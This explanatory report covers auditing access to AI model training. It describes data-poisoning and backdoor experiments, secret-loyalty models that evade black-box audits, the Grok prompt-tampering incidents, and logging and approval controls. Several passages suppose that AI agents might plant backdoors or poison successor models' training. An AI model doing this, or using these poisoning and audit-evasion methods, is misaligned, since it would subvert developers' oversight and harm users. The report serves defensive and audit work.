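# Auditing who can change an AI model's training: internal controls, confidential audits and independent watchdogs

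## How a model's training can be changed, and by whom

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or commands in response to what people type. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The developer does not write these numbers by hand, but chooses the data, goals and corrections that shape them, sometimes with effects it did not foresee. Anyone who can alter the data, goals or corrections can change what the model does for everyone who uses it, often in ways a user would not notice.

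Auditing training access means finding out who can change a model's training, who has changed it, and who approved the changes. Companies have long asked the same questions about their accounts and software. They are harder to answer for a model, because a change to ordinary software leaves an altered line of code that a tool can flag, while a bad training example leaves only small shifts spread across the weights. Most of the evidence about who did what is therefore in the training company's records, which outsiders rarely see.

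### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository has a way to tamper with the model, though a poor one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call it "spray and pray" in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with models, because the attacker cannot tell whether a planted document will get past the company's filters or have the intended effect. The employees who choose the sources and write the filters have much better access.

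Post-training then turns this raw predictor into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations, trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. Fewer people have access to this stage, because the data are mostly private and are handled by the company's own researchers and the contractors who write and rate examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, say that attackers could poison the data through those contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than the web. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies, expecting attacks to come from the web, vet post-training data less strictly than web data. Users also have a little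 influence wherever a company trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a reward signal, the score that determines which outputs the training makes more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or a test program. An engineer who can edit the scoring code, or a manager who can rewrite the raters' instructions, can change the model's behavior without altering any training examples.

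Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. Someone with permission to write to the storage that holds these files can train a different model elsewhere and replace the approved weights with its weights, without needing access to the original training data. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this kind of swap than about crude edits to the weights, which tend to damage performance and so stand out when compared with earlier saved copies.

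The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives with each user's request. The staff who run the product usually control it and can change it by editing the text, without any training. This can make it the quickest way to change a model's behaviour. In 2025, for example, unauthorized edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok changed how it responded to users.

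### Integrity

Information security traditionally aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and knocking the data centre offline breaches availability. Integrity means that data and systems are authentic and uncorrupted, and Banerjee and Aarne define it as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A hidden change to the model, its training data or its training systems breaches integrity.

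Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets too little attention. Companies lose revenue and customers when their services go down, so they have a commercial reason to protect availability. For confidentiality, the research organization RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats and sets out levels of protection.

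They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion comes in three types of rising sophistication:

- A model with a systematic ideological bias leans the same way whenever a political subject comes up. Because it leans all the time, an evaluator can find the bias by asking enough political questions, although people will disagree about what a neutral answer looks like.
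- A model with a basic backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A backdoored coding assistant might write subtly insecure code only when it is working on a government project.
- A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. It would advance the interests of a hidden actor, its principal, across many situations, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

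Other writers use "secret loyalty" more loosely. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the term to any model whose outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum. At one end, a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response. A model comes closer to full loyalty as it acts for its principal in a wider range of circumstances. The looser usage is probably better for auditors, since a board or a customer will care that a model serves somebody undisclosed, however crudely it does so. However, it makes the claim that "secret loyalties already exist" ambiguous, because the claim can be true of one end of the spectrum and false of the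 other.

Lamerton and Roger built narrow loyalties into the open model Qwen-2.5 by fine-tuning it at three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The resulting models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one particular politician if those users had already shown extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise the models behaved as normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those that featured a different politician.

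The researchers then audited the models using only what the models wrote. They tried five standard techniques, including direct questioning and starting the model's answer for it. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, all five found nothing, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. Inspecting the training data worked better. A separate model, given random samples of the training conversations, identified poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. This supports giving auditors access to more than a model's outputs. Data inspection can also fail, however. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which poisoned post-training examples escaped detection by a model that had exact details of how the attack worked.

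### The 250-document result

Researchers used to measure data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, as a share of that data. If an attacker must poison a fixed share, such as 0.1%, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more data. Souly and colleagues tested the fixed-share assumption by training 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the text. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

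Training on 100 poisoned documents did not install the backdoor. Training on 250 did so in models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

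People often quote the number of documents without mentioning the study's limits. The team chose gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and in a side experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting chosen data into a company's training set, rather than producing enough documents.

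Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless apply the figure to a hypothetical model of 5 trillion parameters to show how effective a filter would need to be. Suppose an attack requires about 287,000 poisoned tokens to reach the model, and the filter stops 99.9% of the poison. The attacker then has to plant 287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens such a model would be trained on. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that an observation made at 13 billion parameters also applies to a model almost 400 times larger.

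There is some evidence that poisoned pretraining data can leave a backdoor that survives clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing 0.1% poison, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents, which carry out commands on a computer. A trigger made the agent issue an attacker's command. In the largest model, an ordinary-looking trigger produced that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with only 10.5% for a rare string of characters. Without a trigger the command almost never appeared, and poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

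The backdoor barely showed after pretraining but surfaced once fine-tuning had taught the model the conversation format, so an auditor who tested only the pretrained model would probably have passed it. The dose was also far larger than the famous one, because 0.1% here is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, so it shows that the backdoor can survive at the smaller dose but gives little indication of how strong it would be.

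The experiments also disagree on what happens as models grow. Hu and colleagues found that the attack got stronger with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one named entity over another instead of a trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. Under 15% of the original effect remained at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 40% at 65 million. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so I would not extrapolate either trend very far.

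### Four sources of change

Banerjee and Aarne list the likely attackers as nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. Sorting them by the access they use is more useful for an audit. This gives four cases, excluding strangers who plant documents on the web.

An outsider can steal an employee's credentials. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. Their report opens with a hypothetical case in which foreign operatives trick staff into giving up their logins, study the company's data filters from the inside, and then flood public code repositories with material that will pass those filters. The company's systems treat such an intruder as the employee whose login he is using, so the log will attribute his actions to that employee.

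An employee can act alone, out of ideology or grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited him. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on data, training code and weights, and their actions draw less notice than an executive's. The law deters some of this. Banerjee and Aarne say that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but they know of no court case that has tested whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave him.

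Company leaders can change a model's training through official channels. They can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They can also give the work to employees who believe in its stated purpose. The motive might be commercial or political influence, and some writers fear it could extend to an AI-enabled coup. Among the corporate scandals Banerjee and Aarne cite as precedents, Volkswagen's emissions fraud seems the closest, because the cars' software detected the official test and cut emissions during it.

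The newest possibility is that AI agents will change a model's training. Companies already use their own models to write code, and many aim to automate AI research, which would let agents change the systems that train their successors. An agent might tamper with a successor because its own training left it with goals that nobody intended, or because a person told it to. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing could not yet do this on their own initiative, but expected that to change in the near future.

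These cases need different checks because the definition of integrity covers changes that are secret *or* unauthorized. An unauthorized change lacks permission under the company's own rules, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing the changes made with the changes approved. That comparison will not catch an authorized but concealed change, because the log is complete and the approvals are in order. To find the purpose the company has hidden, somebody who does not answer to the person who gave the order has to examine what the change does and ask who knew.

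| Source of the change | Usual form | What a check has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Unauthorized | Whether the owner of the account really made the change |
| Employee acting alone | Unauthorized, or approved on a false description | Whether a second person understood what the change does |
| Company leaders using official channels | Authorized but concealed | Whether the board and others with a legitimate say knew its purpose |
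| AI agent with write access | Either | Who, if anyone, gave the instruction, and what the agent then did |

Secrecy alone does not prove that a change to a model's training was improper. Companies have good reasons to keep training details private, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves want companies to guard their data filters, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that gets past it. The test is whether the company hid the change from people entitled to know about it, such as its directors, a regulator or a customer who relies on the model's neutrality. Law and contract determine who is entitled to know what, so auditors cannot settle that question by inspecting the model's weights.

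### How likely are secret loyalties?

Researchers have demonstrated backdoors, planted in pretraining or post-training data, and narrow loyalties in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The ICML position paper also describes a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer called the behaviour unintended. The model's answers could not establish whether anyone had intended it, but a good record of changes might have. Nobody has publicly shown a model that schemes for a hidden principal across many situations without a trigger, so that part of the threat is a forecast.

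For the forecast to end in catastrophe, three conditions would all have to hold. First, the model would have to acquire the loyalty its attacker intended, but training can also change behavior it didn't target. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that contained nothing about values went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A loyalty that spread like that would be noticeable, although Lamerton and Roger's models showed little sign of such spread. Second, the model would have to hide the loyalty from developers who can read its written reasoning and close off its private channels. Third, it would have to be capable enough, and in the right position, to do great harm. A model may first meet this third condition when AI systems can train their successors, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on.

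Timing is also a problem for the attacker. A loyalty planted midway through training has to survive the training that follows, and because companies keep updating their models after release, even one planted at the end could be removed. Hu and colleagues showed that a fixed trigger and response can survive ordinary post-training, but whether a broad loyalty would survive is untested.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* responds to the objection that secret loyalties are nothing new, since safety researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. One answer is that somebody creates a secret loyalty deliberately. That person has to choose the principal, obtain access and give instructions, and a defender can look for traces of each step. A misaligned goal that emerges by accident leaves no such traces. On this view, secret loyalties are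 dangerous but easier to defend against than misaligned AI, for several reasons, some stronger than others.

The list of plausible principals, the people a model might be trained to serve, is short enough for an auditor to test for each one. Senior officials of a few states and the heads of AI companies might come to about 25 names, and including every insider with training access might raise the total to between 500 and 2,000. Lamerton and Roger's results give this approach some support. Once their auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the main models and in none from the untrained ones, so thirty questions would expose it a few times. In the versions trained on diluted poisoned data, however, thirty questions exposed it at most once.

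A human attacker would also probably need an AI agent's help to install anything sophisticated, and would have to ask for it in fairly plain language. A company can therefore monitor conversations between its staff and its agents, which is easier than working out what a very capable model is thinking. Rival companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so a customer can use them to check one another's work. That protection weakens if one company pulls far ahead or one attacker gets into several companies. Exposure is also a serious setback for an attacker, because the company can remove the culprit and train the model again, whereas misalignment that arose without an attacker may recur in the next run for the same underlying reasons. Defenders could also rehearse the attack to learn what traces it leaves, but this is the weakest argument because nobody knows whether it would leave any.

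Most of these defences work best against an employee. If one recruit is caught, a foreign state can try again with another. A chief executive may control the logs that would expose him, and somebody would need the authority to remove him. The argument is also only that defending against people is easier than defending against misaligned AI, which is a low bar. It depends on monitoring and record-keeping that AI companies may not yet have.

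## Permissions, approvals and records that limit changes

Most of the tools for monitoring and recording changes to a model are old. Banks and software companies have long restricted who can make a change, required a second person to approve it, and recorded both the change and the approval. An AI company that uses these tools has to apply them to every step of training, because an attacker needs only one unprotected step.

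### One change, from request to release

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that the company's model too often refuses to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. She proposes to fine-tune it on 4,000 example conversations with better answers.

An employee who wants to change a model's training first logs in. A password is weak proof of identity because a fake login page can capture it, so a careful company also requires a physical security key that responds only to the genuine site. If an intruder gets past this check, even the person reviewing the change will believe it came from the employee.

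Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program has only the permissions that the current task requires, and only while the task lasts. An engineer working on fine-tuning might be able to read the existing data and submit new examples, but not edit the reward code or overwrite stored weights. Anthropic described a strict version in an early security post, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Without least privilege, an aggrieved engineer or someone with a stolen account can reach the whole training process.

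Banerjee and Aarne suggest restricting access by dividing work on data filters among separate teams, so that no single insider learns how all the filters work. They concede that this slows people down, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few who still see everything.

The engineer's request then goes to a second authorized person, who reviews the purpose, the examples and the settings before approving it. Without this second approval, one person's mistake or malice is enough to change the model. How well the check works depends heavily on what the reviewer understands. If 40 of the 4,000 conversations are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. Even reading all 4,000 might not help. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalizing from its examples, so neither the trigger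 nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the data.

Once the reviewer approves, the system computes a hash of the dataset and of the training code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The system signs the hashes with a secret key that the engineer does not hold, and the training program rejects any file without a valid signature. This prevents the engineer from getting harmless examples approved and then substituting others before the run.

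The signed package should also show where the examples came from. If another model wrote some of them, the package should name it, because a model can pass on a trait to another model built from the same base, even through examples that look unrelated to that trait. The filter that screens the data needs a signature too, since an insider who swaps it for a worse one can let poisoned examples through without changing the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically planting known bad examples to check whether the filter still catches them.

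Such mechanisms also fail without an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's model Claude criticized the company's August 2026 risk report, and that Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. One criticism was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

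When the run starts, the training system records who launched it, which signed data and code it used, and the settings. Without that record, an investigator who notices odd behaviour a year later cannot tell which run introduced it. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep much more, including the weights before and after every update, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 updates would take 20 petabytes. An auditor cannot check a run by repeating it and comparing the weights, because large training runs do not produce exactly the same weights twice. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making them repeatable.

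At the end of the run, the company saves the new weights as a checkpoint, signs the checkpoint's hash and puts a copy in storage that nobody can overwrite. Without these steps, it would have no trustworthy reference to check the weights against if it suspected that someone had swapped them.

The last step is the decision to release the model. If nobody has to approve a release, an engineer can put an experimental model into service and bypass all the earlier controls. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorize it, and an independent check that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. They also want a record of who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model was meant to behave. The intended behaviour is easy to leave out, but an auditor may need it most, because it is hard to identify unauthorized behaviour without knowing what the company authorized.

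After release, the company has to keep comparing the weights it is serving with the approved ones. That comparison does not cover the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could even contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model, so the prompt needs its own approvals and records.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Anyone who tampers with training has a reason to tamper with the records as well. A hash chain makes that visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns a record of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same record always gives the same string, a tiny edit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that give the same string. The log stores each record with a hash computed from that record and the previous hash:

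`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)`

Here `h_i` is the hash stored with record number i, `h_(i-1)` is the hash before it, and `||` means joining two values end to end. Because each hash is an input to the next, the latest one depends on every record in the log.

In a hash-chained log of 1,000 records, record 400 might show that an engineer replaced a dataset. If he rewrites only that record, the stored hash no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the break. But if he can edit the whole log, he can also recompute hashes 400 to 1,000 in well under a second on an ordinary laptop, which makes the forged log consistent.

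The company therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody who cannot edit the log, such as an outside auditor. The forged chain ends in a different hash from the one she holds, so she can tell that something has changed. She can also detect whether an engineer has deleted the last hundred records, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with nothing visibly wrong. The hash reveals nothing useful about the records, so the company can share it without disclosing its training methods.

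If the company hands over a hash once a day, an engineer can still rewrite any entries added since the last handover, so more frequent handovers give more protection. If several outsiders hold hashes, they should compare them, because the company could keep two versions of the log and show them to different outsiders.

A hash chain protects a record only after somebody writes it. If the engineer described her examples falsely, the chain preserves the false description. If somebody trained a model on machines that do not report to the log, the log has no record of it. The company can make missing records less likely by having the training system write its own records and blocking any run that it cannot record. An auditor can also look for missing runs by sampling other evidence, such as bills for computing time.

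The log also cannot show that a change was wise. Two honest people might approve a dataset that teaches the model to tell nurses the wrong doses, and keep complete and accurate records of the approval.

### Emergencies, administrators and AI agents

Every approval system needs an emergency exception. If a released model starts recommending lethal doses at night, the engineer on duty cannot wait until a reviewer is available. The usual solution is "break-glass" access. The engineer opens a special account, which alerts several colleagues at once, expires after a short time and leaves a record that somebody has to review afterwards. This is much safer if the account can only restore a version of the model that the company has already approved. That should deal with most emergencies, and it gives an intruder no way to introduce anything new. If a company provides no emergency access, its staff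 will probably find a workaround, such as sharing a password.

Exceptions can also become routine. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of safety targets the company has met or changed, includes one from July 2026 on auditing new models for alignment. It let the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy, approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit was complete, and added that the officer "usually will". The company still had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. An auditor would want to know how many exceptions the officer granted and how long each lasted.

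Administrators are a harder problem because they control the permissions. An administrator could give himself permission to change training data, make the change and then remove the permission, or create a second account to approve his own request. To prevent this, the company has to treat changes to permissions like changes to training, requiring approval from someone outside the administrator's team and recording them in a log he cannot edit. Someone administers that log too, so the company always has to trust somebody, but it can make sure that no one person controls the permissions, the log and the outside copy of the hash, although none of these controls restrains a chief executive who can dismiss everyone involved.

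AI agents that write training code make the same controls harder to apply. If an agent works through the account of the engineer who started it, the log will show her name beside changes she has never read. The agent should have its own identity, narrower permissions than hers and no power to approve anything. A second copy of the model is a poor substitute for a second person, because it has the same weights and would share any flaw or loyalty in them. A human reviewer is independent, but agents can write code faster than he can read it, so he may start approving changes without understanding them. One compromise is to reserve human review for changes to data, reward code, permissions and the log itself.

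In a risk report, Anthropic considers whether its own models might plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, or poison those models' training data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, says the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The monitoring is "offline", which normally means it reviews an agent's actions afterwards and cannot block them as they happen.

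### The Grok incidents

Controls of this kind failed publicly twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both failures involved edits to Grok's system prompt, not to its training.

In February, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's explanation, which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin posted on X. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. According to Babuschkin, the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, Musk was not involved, and xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

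Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". Detection did work, since xAI let users see the prompt and they found the edit. But by his own account a single employee could change what Grok told everybody, and xAI was relying on its culture to prevent such changes when it needed to restrict permission to make them.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody got around xAI's review process for prompt changes and edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the review process "was circumvented" but did not say who did it or how.

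xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. The extra checks were the most important of these, because they would turn the review from a rule that staff should follow into a barrier they could not pass.

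Outsiders could check little of this. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported, but its statement included no evidence to show whether the employee had evaded review or had a manager's permission. A complete log, with its latest hash held by an outside party, would have given an auditor a starting point. The public also cannot see whether the new checks exist or work.

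The promise to publish prompts was easier to test. xAI began at once, and Newsday quoted one of the first published instructions, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Two months later, after Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. He recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

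The gap shows the limits of a hash chain. Git, the software behind GitHub, stores each version of a file with a hash that depends on the version before it, and anybody can download a copy. So xAI had a tamper-evident log with copies held by outsiders, but nobody could use the log to find a prompt that had never been entered in it.

A training change would have been harder to catch than either of these edits. Users could read the February instruction, and xAI could delete it. If somebody had fine-tuned the same bias into Grok's weights, users could have detected it only from Grok's answers, and xAI would have had to return to an earlier checkpoint or train the model again.

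### Theft and alteration

Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of how they restrict insiders, but these cover preventing model theft in more detail than preventing changes to a model. A control that works well against theft may do little against alteration, and vice versa.

| Control | Against theft of weights | Against alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving the network | Slow down or block copying | Little help, since the attacker need not take anything out |
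| Encryption of stored weights | Makes a stolen disk useless without the key | Little help against somebody with authorized access |
| Two-person approval | Helps if it covers reading and copying weights | Helps only if it covers changes to data, code and weights |
| Comparing hashes | No help, since copying leaves the original unchanged | Reveals a swap made after approval |

An Anthropic report from May 2025 described two-party authorization, limits on outgoing traffic and a formal process for managing changes. It presented these measures, part of a tier of safeguards called ASL-3, as protection for model weights against non-state attackers. In the same month Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly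 sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the exclusion is a large one for tampering, because the employees who understand training best often have access to it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as it stood in May 2026, lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also says it screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual internal activity and has outsiders assess its security controls. The framework includes integrity among its aims and training data among the assets it protects, but it describes no procedure for approving a change to training data or reward code. OpenAI may well have one, but the framework doesn't specify whether a fine-tuning run needs a second person's approval.

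A policy text by Anthropic counts the unauthorized and malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, separately from their unauthorized removal. Swapping the weights would clearly qualify, but poisoning the training data is a less clear case because it alters the weights only through a training run that the company itself approved.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development. The company wants to use AI to search those records for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". One stated reason is to ensure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated its training. It aims to harden its internal systems more broadly, including model training, by July 2027.

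These are goals, and Anthropic says they may change. It has removed details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full text, so the redactions do little to keep those details from insiders.

Anthropic has prototyped a related control, which checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It began the project because sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training. While building the prototype, the company started signing all internal token traffic between its systems, which has already caught one fault that it describes as extremely rare and benign. The check would detect a swapped model but not a backdoor already present in the approved weights.

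Companies have made less progress on controls earlier in training. In February 2026 Anthropic listed several security projects that it might try. One was a pilot of a strong form of least privilege, in which staff would work with models only through restricted software interfaces, even for research and training, and never handle the raw weights. Another was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. Neither was among the two projects that Anthropic chose in April. Companies may hesitate over such measures partly because they slow work. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of them do so enough to discourage adoption.

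Anthropic also tried regularly reviewing a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It stopped running the review routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had not already caught, and a later re-run also flagged nothing. Stopping made sense if the aim was to catch honest mistakes. But the results are much weaker evidence against deliberate tampering, because Anthropic designed the review to find conflicts that Claude could detect, and a capable insider would choose examples that Claude would let through.

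## How an auditor checks who changed training

A company can have permissions, approvals and logs on paper without using them. Before hackers broke into it in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched security holes it knew about. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish between asking whether a control would work if everybody followed it and asking whether everybody does follow it. An auditor of training access asks both questions about the rules on who can change a model.

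### Has anybody done one?

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published an audit of who can change the training of a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models). A company may have commissioned such an audit privately.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025. They wanted auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, including training processes and governance records, and concluded that such audits did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested what models could do or tended to do, and seldom examined a company's own controls. AI companies hold general security certificates, as Gomez and colleagues note, but the public cannot tell from a certificate alone whether anyone checked who could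 edit the training data.

Outsiders have since had more access, though for other purposes. In 2026 three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The three researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

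In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor could use that access to examine changes to training. But the announced tasks are to assess how models behave and whether OpenAI's monitoring and safeguards work, not to establish who can change training. Anthropic has promised its outside evaluators access like an employee's, including being able to observe training, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but it has not settled the standards for that access.

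### The audit, step by step

There seems to be no established procedure for such an audit at an AI company either. The one below is a reconstruction based on how auditors ordinarily check access to payroll, banking and other business systems. Labels mark the steps for which researchers have proposed a version for AI companies.

1. **Define the models and the period** (reconstruction). The auditor names the released models she will examine and fixes the period in writing before she sees any records, so that the company cannot narrow either one later. A calendar year is a poor choice of period because a model keeps much of what it learned in earlier training. For each released model, the period should start when pretraining started.

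The auditor also has to define what counts as a change. New data, filters, reward code, raters' instructions, weights, system prompts and permissions all count, and so do adjustments to a run in progress. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) describes a tool that lets a researcher, a script or an AI agent alter a live run, for instance by changing how heavily it samples from one data source. An auditor who checked only the data files would miss that change, because it doesn't edit them. The tool keeps a journal of each request, with its source and result, which is the kind of record the auditor needs.

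2. **List every human and machine identity with training access** (reconstruction). The auditor extracts this list from the systems that store data, run training and manage logins. If she asks managers for it instead, she will get the people they already know about. The list should include contractors, administrators, automated jobs and AI agents. She compares it with staff records to find accounts that still work after their owners have left, and asks for a named person responsible for each machine identity.

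Indirect access is easier to overlook. An engineer who lacks permission to edit the reward code may still be able to edit the script that installs it. A help-desk worker who can reset a researcher's login can, in effect, do whatever that researcher can.

3. **Compare actual permissions with policy** (reconstruction). Suppose the policy allows 8 people to edit the reward code and the system allows 31. The 23 extra permissions are an exception even if nobody used them. The auditor needs the history of permissions as well as today's settings, since an administrator could have granted one for an afternoon and then removed it. She also judges the policy itself. If it lets an engineer choose his own reviewer, two friends can approve anything they like without breaking a rule.

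4. **Match logged changes to approvals** (proposed for AI companies). The auditor first checks the log against a hash held outside the company, to make sure nobody has rewritten it. For each change, she then looks for an approval that came before the change, from an authorized person other than the one who requested it, and that covers exactly the data and code used. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which auditors search the history of training code and settings for unauthorized or undocumented changes that could introduce a backdoor.

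*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that companies record waivers as well as approvals. A waiver lets somebody skip a rule, so the auditor should check who granted it and whether that person had the authority to do so.

5. **Trace selected changes to their data and results** (proposed for AI companies). Take the engineer's 4,000 example conversations about drug doses. The auditor opens them, checks that they match the description and finds out where they came from. She compares test results from before and after the run, and asks the reviewer what he thought he was approving.

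She also works backwards from the released model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes records that link released weights to particular training runs, data and approvals. Gomez and colleagues propose checking that a company released the same model it tested for safety, and tracing worrying outputs to their source in the data.

The auditor has to choose which training changes to examine and which staff to interview, because a company with something to hide would choose ones that don't reveal it. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff who may speak to Apollo Research, one of its four outside assessors.

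6. **Attempt a prohibited change in a safe copy** (reconstruction, with a related proposal for AI). The company sets up an isolated copy of its training system, with the real permission settings and a small model that it will throw away. Using an ordinary engineer's account, a tester tries to train on unapproved data, approve his own request, swap a file after approval and delete a log entry. The auditor notes whether the system blocked each attempt, alerted anyone and recorded it.

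This step matters because a log with no violations could mean either that nobody broke the rules or that the system fails to record violations. A test in a copy of the system is informative only if the copy has the same settings as the live system, so the auditor compares their settings. Banerjee and Aarne propose a more ambitious exercise, in which US intelligence teams would test AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms would try to poison frontier models.

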